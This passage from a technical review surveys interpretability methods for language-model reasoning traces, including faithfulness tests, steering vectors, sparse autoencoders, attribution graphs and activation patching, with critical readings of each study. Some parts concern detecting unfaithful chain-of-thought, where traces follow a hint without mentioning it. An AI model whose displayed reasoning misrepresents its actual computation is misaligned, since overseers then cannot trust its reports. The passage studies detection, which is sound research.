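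They then used the credit to train models to write shorter traces. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's average response fell 62%, from 6,557 to 2,491 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 73.9%. Most of the accuracy gain probably doesn't come from the credit, because an earlier method, which supplied the length-based reward but gave no credit to individual steps, reached 73.7% with 4,233 tokens.

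Li and colleagues also compared unlearning with numerical changes based on Zhao and colleagues' method, using each to decide which steps to protect during training. On the smaller model, the two gave similar accuracy, but unlearning led to shorter responses and a higher combined score for accuracy and length (0.90 versus 0.80). This suggests that unlearning gives a more useful training signal, though not necessarily a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

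### Why the tests disagree

The same step can pass one test and fail the other. The table shows what we might expect for three lines of the base-16 trace:

| Step | Altering the text | Unlearning, then answering without a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits. | Little effect if the model recalls the correct fact | Large effect if the answer depends on that fact |
| In decimal the number is 419,430. | Large effect if the new number has a different bit count | Little effect if the model doesn't do this calculation when it answers immediately |
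| So the number has 19 bits. | Large effect if the model copies the new number | Large effect if the training makes "19" less likely as an answer |

The first line states general knowledge, which the model can supply from its weights even if the text is wrong. The second states a result that the model worked out during the trace, and the text may be the only place later steps can get it. In the third case, both tests may show a large effect, but neither would show that the model reasoned from the sentence.

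Unlearning is also less suited to mathematics and code, where the same numbers and symbols recur throughout. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, warn that making these less likely may disrupt unrelated calculations without removing the knowledge behind the step. Li and colleagues' check on unrelated problems compares high-credit with low-credit steps, so it would not reveal damage common to both. Published results therefore come mainly from mathematics for numerical changes and from factual questions for FUR.

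Sun and colleagues trained models to improve one kind of faithfulness and measured the effect on the other. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they sampled 40 traces and trained the model to produce traces like those that scored best on one test. The weight-based score was the share of steps that changed the answer when the model unlearned them. Four text-based tests altered the trace by shortening it, adding a mistake to it, paraphrasing it or replacing it with dots. A fifth, used only for evaluation, checked whether the trace and the answer depended on the same words in the question.

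Training on a text-based test improved the weight-based score in 40 of 48 cases (83%), and training on the weight-based score improved the text-based scores in 47 of 55 cases (85%). These rates are almost the same, although Sun and colleagues conclude that weight-based training transfers more consistently. The 85% figure leaves out one training run because its text-based results were exceptionally poor. Including it gives 48 of 60 cases, or 80%.

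The results show that the two kinds of score are related. For 15% to 25% of questions, the trace with the best weight-based score also scored best on a given text-based test. If the scores were unrelated, this would happen for about 2.5% of questions, ignoring ties. But the two kinds of score mostly improved on different traces. In one model, only one to three of the 20 traces whose weight-based score rose most were also among the 20 that improved most on any given text-based test.

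The disagreement also depends on the model. Zaman and Srivastava ran both kinds of test on traces that had followed a hint without mentioning it. Gemma 3 4B scored relatively well when they replaced the trace with three dots and relatively poorly with FUR, while two Llama models showed the opposite pattern. For Llama 3 8B, the low score with dots came largely from empty or broken traces. For the other Llama model, a researcher who used only the dots would conclude that the trace mattered less than a researcher who used only FUR would.

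## Which internal directions produce a kind of reasoning?

Researchers can also change the model's activations while it writes, without editing the text or the weights, and see what kind of steps follow. They usually do this by adding a steering vector, which is a list of numbers, to the activations at one layer. If adding it makes the model backtrack more often (abandon its approach for another), the vector's direction has some influence on backtracking. This method explains a kind of step across many traces, but not why a particular step appeared.

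### Computing and adding a steering vector

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, computed such vectors for three distilled DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters:

1. The model writes traces for 500 tasks, and GPT-4o labels the passages that backtrack, express uncertainty, test an example or add outside knowledge.
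2. For each behaviour, the researchers average the activations over the labelled passages. They include the token just before each passage, where the model may be deciding what to do.
3. They subtract the average activation over all the traces.
4. They rescale the result to the typical size of an activation, then add it to or subtract it from the activations while the model works on new tasks.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) in backtracking passages and (1, 1) overall. Subtracting the overall average leaves (2, 0), so whatever the passages share with ordinary text cancels out. But anything else that tends to accompany backtracking, such as the word "Wait", remains in the vector. Zhao and colleagues computed their TrueThinking direction with the same kind of subtraction.

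The researchers chose a layer by using gradients to estimate how much the vector at each layer would change the model's next-token predictions. The estimated effect was largest in the middle layers. They excluded the earliest layers, where the vectors mostly reflected particular tokens.

On 50 new tasks, adding a behaviour's vector increased the share of text that showed that behaviour, and subtracting it reduced that share. This is good evidence that the vectors influence what the model writes. It doesn't show whether the model reasons better or worse as a result, or what the vectors represent.

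### A direction that the base model already has

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of the backtracking direction. They compared an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model with its base model, Llama 3.1 8B. They ran both models on the same 300 traces, all written by the reasoning model, and computed a backtracking vector from each model's activations. They used activations from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence, because these worked better than activations from the backtracking passage itself.

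The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model at layer 10 caused about as much backtracking as adding the reasoning model's own. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something relevant, and that reasoning training connects it to backtracking.

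Several controls support the first half of this conclusion. Vectors from deduction or problem setup had much weaker effects, as did the average activation. Random noise had some effect, so a small increase in "Wait" would not be convincing on its own. In a logit-lens test of which words each vector promotes, the base-derived vector did not raise the scores of "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers raised those scores but were less effective for steering.

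The second half is harder to establish, because the experiment counted only how often the words "wait" and "hmm" appeared. A base model that reconsidered its answer without using those words would score zero. The direction is also only part of the mechanism. It was present throughout the traces, the model sometimes backtracked without it, and adding a small amount of it had little effect.

The choice of keywords can affect both the vector and the result. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a keyword may appear without a real change of approach, and that including these coincidental matches dilutes the vector.

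### Backtracking or low confidence?

The base model might represent doubt about the preceding text, and the reasoning model might then act on that doubt. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea on three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. In about 87% of rollouts, the models proposed only one distinct answer, but they proposed an answer about eight times on average before stopping.

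At each proposal, the researchers appended "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the model's probabilities for the digits. They computed a confidence vector by subtracting the average activation in low-confidence cases from the average in high-confidence cases. For comparison, they computed a commitment vector from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones.

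They then added or subtracted each vector and measured both the model's stated confidence and the probability that the next word would begin backtracking. The table shows the difference between adding and subtracting for the best version of each vector.

| Model | Backtracking: commitment vector | Backtracking: confidence vector | Stated confidence: commitment vector | Stated confidence: confidence vector |
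|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 55.6 points | 58.5 points | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64.1 points | 64.5 points | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 32B | 81.4 points | 74.4 points | 0.6 | 6.1 |

The confidence vector controls backtracking about as well as a vector made for that purpose, even though it comes from a question about confidence that doesn't appear in ordinary traces. The reverse effect is much weaker. Cheng and colleagues write that the commitment vector cannot steer stated confidence, but in two of the models it shifts stated confidence by about one point out of nine.

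The effect lasts beyond the next word. When the researchers kept adding the confidence vector after an early proposal, the models made 4.2 fewer additional proposals and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy. Subtracting the vector added about 2,500 tokens. This suggests that earlier studies were at least partly steering the model's confidence, which affects backtracking among other things. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a similar direction for whether the model is on the right track, and also reports consistent steering effects across the middle and later layers.

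### Steering a base model to reason

If base models already represent what reasoning requires, adding the right vectors at the right times might make them reason. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, using nine pairs of models, each a base model and a reasoning model made from it.

They first let the data define the kinds of step, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, or features, and rewrites each activation *x* as a combination of a few of them:

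x ≈ b + Σᵢ zᵢfᵢ,

where fᵢ is a feature, *b* is a constant vector and most of the strengths zᵢ are zero. Such dictionaries usually contain many thousands of features. Here the researchers tried only 5 to 50, allowed three to be active at once, and trained on the average activation of each sentence. With so few features, the autoencoder has to sort sentences into broad groups, such as "Problem Decomposition" or "Performing Calculations". A language model supplied the names.

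The groups were stable when the researchers retrained one autoencoder with different random starting points. An average of 93.3% of the features reappeared, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large dictionaries. The groups' names were less certain. A person who named 15 groups without seeing the model's labels chose an equivalent name for eight and a partly matching one for six.

The researchers then trained one steering vector per group in the base model. They ran the base model on text generated by the reasoning model and marked every token where the base model would have produced a different one. At each of these points, the autoencoder used the reasoning model's activations to assign a group. Training adjusted that group's vector and a small network that sets its strength so that the base model would predict the reasoning model's next token.

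The finished hybrid writes one token at a time:

1. Both models read the text so far and predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine the group, the software adds the group's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model chooses the token.

The main measure is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid recovers:

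recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base).

For example, one 32-billion-parameter base model solves 61.1% of the problems in MATH-500, its hybrid 81.8% and the reasoning model 95.8%. The hybrid recovers 20.7 points of the 34.7-point gap between the base and reasoning models, or about 60%. The table gives the results for all nine pairs. A negative figure means steering made the base model worse.

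| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83% | 95% | 107% | 5–7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71% | 83% | 88% | 5–9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 88% | 50% | 49% | 6–7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% | 49% | 12% |
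| DeepSeek Qwen 1.5B | Distillation | −3% | 6% | −9% | 12–16% |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | Distillation | −3% | 1% | −6% | 13–18% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 14B | Distillation | 22% | 18% | 15% | 13–15% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 32B | Distillation | 32% | 15% | 13% | 23–24% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 29% | 14% | 16% | 22–29% |

Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of about 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for the distilled ones. The 76% is the average over all three sets of problems. The same average for the distilled models is about 8%, and leaving out the last set gives 11%. The difference between the two groups of models is large with either figure.

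They interpret it as a difference in what the two kinds of training teach. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own successful attempts, so the model mainly learns when to use abilities it already has. Distillation trains a model to imitate another model's traces, which may require abilities it lacks. Larger distilled models recover more, perhaps because their base models already have more of these abilities.

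The best evidence comes from the 32-billion-parameter models, because the reinforcement-learning pair and the distilled pair share a base model, and the accuracy gap between base and reasoning model is similar in both. On MATH-500, steering raised accuracy by 20.7 points with vectors from the reinforcement-learning pair, but only by about 5 points with vectors from the distilled pair. The smaller models are harder to compare because the 0.5-billion-parameter reasoning model is only 9 points better than its base model on MATH-500, while the distilled Llama model is 62 points better than its own.

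The hybrid for the distilled Llama pair recovered almost none of the gap. This fits the finding by Ward and colleagues, who studied the same pair, that the backtracking vector had no effect in the base model. But a failure to recover the gap may reflect the method instead of the training, and Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that a better way of finding vectors might recover more.

### What the hybrid borrows from the reasoning model

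The hybrid runs the complete reasoning model at every token, so it is more than a base model with a few adjustments. It uses the reasoning model to detect where the base model is about to choose differently from it, and uses the reasoning model's activations to select a vector. The researchers also used the reasoning model's text as the target when they trained the vectors and the network that sets their strength.

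The low share of steered tokens can therefore be misleading. In the reinforcement-learning pairs, the hybrid steers only about 5% to 12% of tokens, but these are exactly the tokens where the base model and the reasoning model disagree. Everywhere else, the hybrid writes what the reasoning model would have written, so if steering always led the base model to the reasoning model's choice, the hybrid would copy the reasoning model word for word.

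Even so few interventions, from such a small set of vectors, could in principle carry enough information to produce correct answers directly, though Venhoff and colleagues argue that they cannot. Choosing among 15 vectors conveys up to 3.9 bits, so 40 choices in a 400-token solution could convey about 156 bits, while specifying a whole number below 1,000 takes only 10. Nothing suggests that the vectors encode answers in this way. But the reasoning model may well have better information about where the solution is going, and its choices of vector can convey some of it.

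The researchers tested the parts of the method on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, where the full hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500:

- With a randomly chosen group at each point, recovery fell to between 20% and 28%.
- With random vectors in place of the trained ones, the hybrid did worse than the base model.
- With steering at random positions, recovery was −8% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one.

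So the vectors do have an effect, and it depends on which vector is applied and when. None of these tests shows how much of the reasoning model the hybrid needs. One could test this by training a small classifier to choose the vector and the timing from the base model's activations alone. If the hybrid then worked nearly as well, that would be much stronger evidence that reinforcement learning mainly teaches timing.

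The base model also received only the question and "A:", so that the prompt itself would not induce reasoning, while the reasoning model was instructed to reason step by step. A better prompt might close part of the gap between the two models without steering. In the reinforcement-learning pairs, the most common groups were steps such as calculating, listing the given data and stating the answer, which many base models can already produce when prompted.

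Some of the hybrid's text does look like more than that. In one problem, the task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The hybrid first arrived at 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and reached the correct answer of 17, while the base model got the problem wrong.

### Three ways to find features

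Other researchers use sparse autoencoders to find features in the reasoning model itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce RISE in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce SAE-Steering in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder on whole reasoning steps in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*.

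| | RISE | SAE-Steering | Step-level autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | The activation at the line break that ends a step | The activation at each token | The text of a step and everything before it |
| **Choice of features** | Active in steps that GPT-5 labels as reflection or backtracking | Raise the scores of keywords, then work best in steering trials | Respond to recurring patterns in the text |
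| **Main test** | Count reflective steps after steering | Judges compare steered and normal continuations | Predict properties of the step from its features |

RISE finds its 2,048 features without labels, but needs labels afterwards to identify those related to reflection. The researchers average these features into a unit vector *w* and, at the end of each step, change the activation *h* in proportion to how much of *w* it already contains. Removing that component once gives

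h′ = h − w(w · h).

On AIME 2025 problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote an average of 90.5 reflective steps without intervention. Weakening the component reduced the average to 73.6 or 58.6, depending on the strength of the intervention, and amplifying it raised the average to 131.0 or 166.9. The same vector also worked on science and logic questions.

Zhang and colleagues also searched, without using labels, for features that made the model's predictions more certain. Steering with these features reduced the number of backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9 and the number of reflective steps to 33.8. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one question in 30. Steps that would have begun with "Wait" more often began with a calculation. Like the results of Cheng and colleagues, this connects backtracking with low confidence.

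SAE-Steering starts with 65,536 features and computes how much each raises the score of every word in the vocabulary. It keeps features that strongly favour keywords for a strategy, which leaves 143 for one 8-billion-parameter model and 357 for another. It then tries each remaining feature on 50 problems and keeps the one that most often produces the strategy, according to GPT-4o. In tests with three judges, the selected features produced the intended strategy in 76% of cases on AIME problems, compared with 62% for vectors from labelled passages and 41% for raising the keywords' scores directly.

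Fang and colleagues used these features to correct wrong answers. They added "wait" to a failed solution and had a trained classifier choose a strategy for the continuation. The Llama-based DeepSeek model then corrected 33% of its wrong answers on MATH-500, compared with 21% with "wait" alone. Fang and colleagues call the average gain of 7 points across models and tests an improvement in accuracy, but it applies only to answers already known to be wrong. The method might also make some correct answers wrong.

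RISE and SAE-Steering both steer at the model's last layer in their main experiments, which limits what their results can show. After the last layer, no attention head reads the changed activation, so the change can only affect the choice of the next token. RISE therefore affects the next step only through its first token, and the model continues normally from there. SAE-Steering acts at every token, which is close to raising the scores of a fixed mixture of words throughout the passage. That mixture works better than a list of keywords, but this doesn't show that the feature represents a strategy. Fang and colleagues also found effective features in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, where steering can affect later computation.

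The step-level autoencoder is instead meant to isolate what each step adds. Its encoder reads a step together with the earlier ones and compresses that step into a few active features. Its decoder reconstructs the step from these features and the earlier text, so the features need to store only what is new. When the researchers decoded the features of one step after an unrelated text, the result contained almost nothing from the original context.

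These features predict whether a step in a GSM8K solution is correct with 79% to 81% accuracy, compared with 70% for always guessing the more common label. The encoder reads the finished step, so this result doesn't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that a model has some information about whether a step is correct before writing it. The encoder is also a separately trained network, so its features need not match anything in the model that wrote the solution. The only evidence from changing features is two examples. In one, swapping features between two solutions also swapped their order of operations. These changes affected the autoencoder's own decoder, not a reasoning model.

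### Features that respond to words

A feature that is active when a model reconsiders might represent doubt, or it might only respond to the word "Wait". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparse autoencoders tend to find features that respond to particular words. Training penalises the total strength of the active features. One strong feature can represent a recurring word with little penalty, while the many ways of reconsidering an argument may be spread thinly over many directions.

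Suppose a word contributes a strength of 1 along one direction, and the rest of the activation has the same total squared strength but is spread over 100 directions, with about 0.1 in each. If the penalty subtracts 0.15 from every strength, the word's strength falls to 0.85 and most of the others fall to zero. The word keeps 72% of its squared strength, while the rest of the activation keeps about 5%.

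To test this on real models, the researchers selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary web text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted into web text a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activate each feature. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, counting weak responses and taking the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of features had a large response.

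For features that passed this test, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the feature detected and then tried to write two kinds of counterexamples: texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning that should no longer activate it. None of the 248 features tested this way counted as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

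The standard is very strict. A language model given up to ten rounds of attempts may find exceptions to almost any feature, and the main experiments don't check whether a feature of known meaning would pass. Ma and colleagues also note that information about reasoning could be spread over many features. Their results show that a difference in activity between reasoning and other text is poor evidence of what a single feature means.

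This affects the positive results to different degrees:

- **RISE** is the most exposed, because it selects features by their activity in labelled steps. Ma and colleagues did not test its features, but the change from "Wait" to calculations at the start of steps is what one would expect if they mainly control wording.
- **SAE-Steering** selects features by what they do to the output. A feature can respond to a single word and still cause the model to change strategy, so the steering results stand. The claim that each feature isolates a strategy is in more doubt.
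- **The hybrid models** depend on separately trained vectors and on accuracy. If some of the groups reflect wording, their names may be wrong, but the recovered accuracy remains.
- **Steering vectors from contrasting passages** do not come from an autoencoder, although they can pick up wording in the same way. Ward and colleagues' vector is the best protected, because it comes from text before the backtracking and does not directly favour the expected words.

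Ma and colleagues' own steering experiment adds little evidence. They amplified three features in Gemma 3 12B and report minimal changes or losses in accuracy. But amplifying one feature reduced accuracy on GPQA science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%, probably because it damaged the model's abilities in general.

Whole activations seem to contain more information than the words of the current step. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, trained classifiers to recognise eight operations, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. For Qwen3-8B, a classifier that used activations had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.85 for one that used only the words. Some of that advantage may come from the surrounding text, which affects the activations but was not available to the word-based classifier. When the researchers blocked attention to the previous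 30 tokens, the activation at the start of a step matched its operation less well, which is causal evidence that the earlier text helps to form the representation. They did not steer the model with these directions, so it remains untested whether the directions also make it recall a formula or start a calculation.

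## Which internal computation produces a step, and where does it go wrong?

Suppose the base-16 model had calculated 619,430 instead of 419,430 and answered 20. Resampling could show that this line led to the wrong answer, but not how the network produced the wrong number. To find out, researchers trace the computation behind a single token through the layers, or copy activations from one run of the model into another.

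### Transcoders and attribution graphs

The numbers inside a layer's feed-forward network are hard to interpret because most of them take part in many unrelated calculations. A transcoder is a substitute that does roughly the same job with only a few active features. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation, whereas a transcoder takes the feed-forward network's input *x* and predicts its output:

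f = TopK(ReLU(W₁x + b₁))

output ≈ W₂f + b₂

Training determines the matrices W and the constants b. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and TopK keeps only the *k* strongest features.

With transcoders in place, researchers can draw an attribution graph for one prediction. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the candidates for the next token. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, define the weight of an arrow from a source *s* to a target *t* as

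A = aₛ · wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ is the amount that each unit of it adds to the target. If a multiplication feature has an activation of 3 and each unit adds 0.4 to the score of the word "Multiply", the arrow has a weight of 1.2. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 came from graphs of this kind.

Because no transcoder is exact, researchers usually add an error term equal to the difference between the real output and the transcoder's, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes. The substitute model then matches the original on the prompt being analyzed, but any influence that passes through the error terms remains unexplained. The method also holds the attention weights fixed, so a graph can show that a number in line 5 influenced line 7, but not why the model attended to line 5.

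### Detecting a wrong step from its graph

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, use these graphs to detect mistakes. Their group, at Meta, is not the one behind the True-Thinking Score. The method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), has four stages:

1. **Replace.** They train a transcoder for each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active for any token.
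2. **Trace.** They build one attribution graph per step, at the step's last token, with up to 4,096 features and 10 candidates for the next token.
3. **Summarise.** They keep the nodes and arrows that account for most of the influence on the output, and reduce the graph to a list of numbers. These include the probability of the top candidate, the number of active features in each layer, their average strength, and the length of the shortest path from input to output.
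4. **Classify.** They train a classifier, made of many small decision trees, to predict from these numbers whether the step is correct.

The classifier uses how confident the model is about the next token, how many features are active, how strong they are and how they connect. It does not use the text or the meaning of any feature.

Llama solved arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and False", and GSM8K problems. A larger Llama model judged each step. For the first two tasks, a program also checked the steps, and the researchers kept only the steps on which the program and the larger model agreed. They discarded everything after the first mistake in a trace because it is unclear whether a valid calculation that uses a wrong number counts as correct.

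The main measure, AUROC, is the same as the AUC used for probes. It is the chance that the classifier gives a random incorrect step a higher error score than a random correct one, so guessing would get 50%. The last row of the table follows from the other numbers.

| | Arithmetic | GSM8K | Boolean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that are incorrect | 1.2% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| AUROC of CRV | 92.47% | 70.17% | 75.87% |
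| AUROC of the best other method | 76.45% | 62.55% | 58.81% |
| Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors | 37.1% | 79.6% | 79.2% |
| Flagged steps that are really errors | 3.0% | 7.8% | 0.24% |

AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, but the usefulness of a warning does. If π is the share of steps that are incorrect, *t* the share of errors caught and *f* the share of correct steps flagged, then

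precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Of 10,000 Boolean steps, about 20 are incorrect. To catch 19 of them, CRV also flags about 7,900 correct ones. About one in 417 flagged steps is therefore incorrect, compared with one in 500 of all steps. A stricter threshold catches fewer errors but raises fewer false alarms. Averaged over all thresholds, precision is 28.9% for arithmetic, 14.3% for GSM8K and 1.0% for Boolean expressions. CRV is thus far better than guessing on arithmetic, but it would be a poor error detector for the Boolean task.

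The comparison with other methods is also less impressive than it looks. On arithmetic and GSM8K, the strongest competitor is an untrained formula applied to the model's output scores. The researchers also trained probes on the activations, but these scored only 53% to 56%. On two of the three tasks, the probes did best at the layer that only looks up the input tokens' embeddings, before any further computation. The probes may have trained badly because the data was so unbalanced. On GSM8K, the judge also had to label introductory remarks as correct, so a classifier could gain some accuracy just by distinguishing remarks from calculations.

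### Before or after the mistake?

CRV builds its graphs at the last token of a step, when the model has already written the step and is predicting what comes next. The graphs therefore show the state of the network after a mistake, not the computation that produced it. Zhao and colleagues also tried graphs from the last token of the previous step. The AUROC on arithmetic fell from 92.5% to 86.0%, which is still high. Either the network shows signs of a coming error, or the classifier detects situations in which errors are likely.

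They report that the later graphs did better on nearly all measures, but the earlier graphs did better in four of nine comparisons, including two of three on GSM8K. Neither version analyzes the token where the model chooses the wrong number or operation.

Zhao and colleagues call the summary of a graph a structural fingerprint, but the numbers in it that describe connections between nodes matter least. Leaving them out lowered the AUROC on arithmetic by 1.6 points, while leaving out those that describe the strength and influence of individual nodes lowered it by 4.2 points.

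The fingerprint of an error also differs from task to task. The table shows the AUROC for each combination of training and test data:

| Trained on | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on Boolean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| GSM8K | 55.1% | 70.2% | 45.8% |
| Boolean | 69.6% | 44.4% | 75.9% |
| All three | 90.5% | 70.6% | 65.2% |

A classifier trained on Boolean expressions does worse than guessing on GSM8K. Training on all three tasks works well for arithmetic and GSM8K but lowers the score on Boolean expressions by more than 10 points. The researchers conclude that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways inside the network. The classifier might instead learn which steps of a given task are difficult. It does more than recognise long expressions, because it kept its lead on arithmetic when expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators were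 considered separately.

They also plot the fingerprints in two dimensions and find a region with only correct steps, which they call a "zone of computational integrity". This is weak evidence of a real boundary. Correct steps outnumber incorrect ones by at least 14 to 1 in every task, so they would cover a larger area even if both came from the same distribution.

### Two corrected mistakes

The paper says that it establishes the causal role of the error signatures, because changing a single feature corrected the model's reasoning. It supports this with two cases, both in arithmetic:

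- **Multiplying too early.** For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model wrote 5 + 9 = 14, then 7 × 14 = 98, and answered 105. The researchers found a very active multiplication feature and set it to zero just before the mistake. The model then added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147.
- **Misreading a minus sign.** For −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model correctly reached 41, then subtracted it from −1 and answered −42. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and answered −41.

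These cases show that single features can change which operation the model chooses. They are much weaker evidence that the pattern the classifier detects causes errors, because the classifier uses totals and averages over the whole graph, while the researchers had to interpret the graph to pick a feature. They also had to understand each mistake to repair it, since they suppressed multiplication in one case and amplified it in the other.

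In the first case, the feature was in the last layer, where a change can affect only the choice of the next token, as with RISE. The intervention may therefore have done little more than make the word "Multiply" less likely. The researchers don't report a success rate over a larger set of errors or a comparison with other active features, and they don't test whether the same changes would make correct steps wrong. The experiment is better described as "exploratory", the researchers' own word for it.

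### Graphs for longer traces

Zhao and colleagues chose a model that wasn't trained for long reasoning, because searching and backtracking would make it harder to isolate a single step. All their results come from this one model, and they say CRV takes too much computation for routine use. Training the transcoders took 32 high-end graphics processors. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that one graph takes between a few seconds and a minute or two, with a 14-billion-parameter model taking the longest. An average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' study has 4,208 tokens, so making a graph for every token would take almost three days at one minute each.

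Shen and colleagues save compute by tracing only a few tokens per sentence. They discard tokens that the model was almost certain to write. They replace each remaining token, regenerate the rest of the sentence, and keep the tokens whose replacement changes it most. To detect traces that misrepresent the model's computation, they build one map of the trace from the attribution graphs and another from the displayed sentences, and treat a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithfulness. They report better detection than earlier methods on four datasets.

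However, both maps come from the model's activations. The map of the displayed text averages the activations over each sentence, so a mismatch shows that two internal descriptions differ, not necessarily that the text is misleading. The tracing also includes only features at the selected tokens, so if a hint in the prompt determined the answer, the graph would omit the features at the hint.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) instead limits the graph to what reasoning training added. Its transcoders represent the difference between a base model and the reasoning model made from it. Their features are the graph's nodes, and the base model's computation only connects them. This is useful for studying what changed in training, but the graph leaves out anything the base model could already do, which may include much of the arithmetic.

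### Copying activations between runs

In activation patching, which requires no transcoder, researchers run a model on the same question under two conditions, copy an activation from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas did this with two models on 1,319 GSM8K problems in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026). In one run the model reasoned step by step, and in the other it had to answer immediately. They copied the activation of one token in the reasoning trace to the end of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

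Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with a trace and 8.7% without one. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one copied activation led to the correct answer, even when the original trace had been wrong. But the researchers tried every token at about half of the layers. A trace of 150 tokens allows roughly 2,500 attempts, and if each had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. The average success rate is more informative:

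| Source of the activation | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| People and things | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Results of calculations | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| Numbers that go into calculations | 13.2% | 11.5% |
| First quarter of the trace | 33.6% | 36.0% |
| Last quarter of the trace | 22.0% | 23.2% |

Activations from verbs and early tokens work best, and Mehrafarin and colleagues find that activations from language tokens more often make the model write out successful reasoning. If the activations contained the solution, those from calculated results and late tokens should work best. The copied activation may therefore mainly switch the model back to step-by-step reasoning, so that it solves the problem from scratch. When the researchers replaced successful activations with random vectors of the same size, 20.7% still led to the correct answer, so most of the effect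 depends on what they copied.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) repeats the procedure at three late layers and sorts the activations by whether they recover the answer. This lets researchers compare successful and unsuccessful activations from the same trace.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, copy the outputs of individual attention heads. They use Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and 32 short word problems. One prompt includes an example with reasoning, and the other an example with only an answer. Both examples contain the phrase "The answer is", which marks the point where the model commits to a number. The procedure has five steps:

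1. Record the output of every head at every token of the reasoning run.
2. Copy one head's output from one token into the same head of the direct run, right after "The answer is".
3. Measure how close the prediction comes to that of the reasoning run, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
4. Repeat this for every token and head, and average the results by part of speech, such as verbs or numbers.
5. Select the three best heads for each part of speech and copy all of their outputs at once.

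The method is sequential because it goes through the whole trace for activations to copy, but it always inserts them at the same place.

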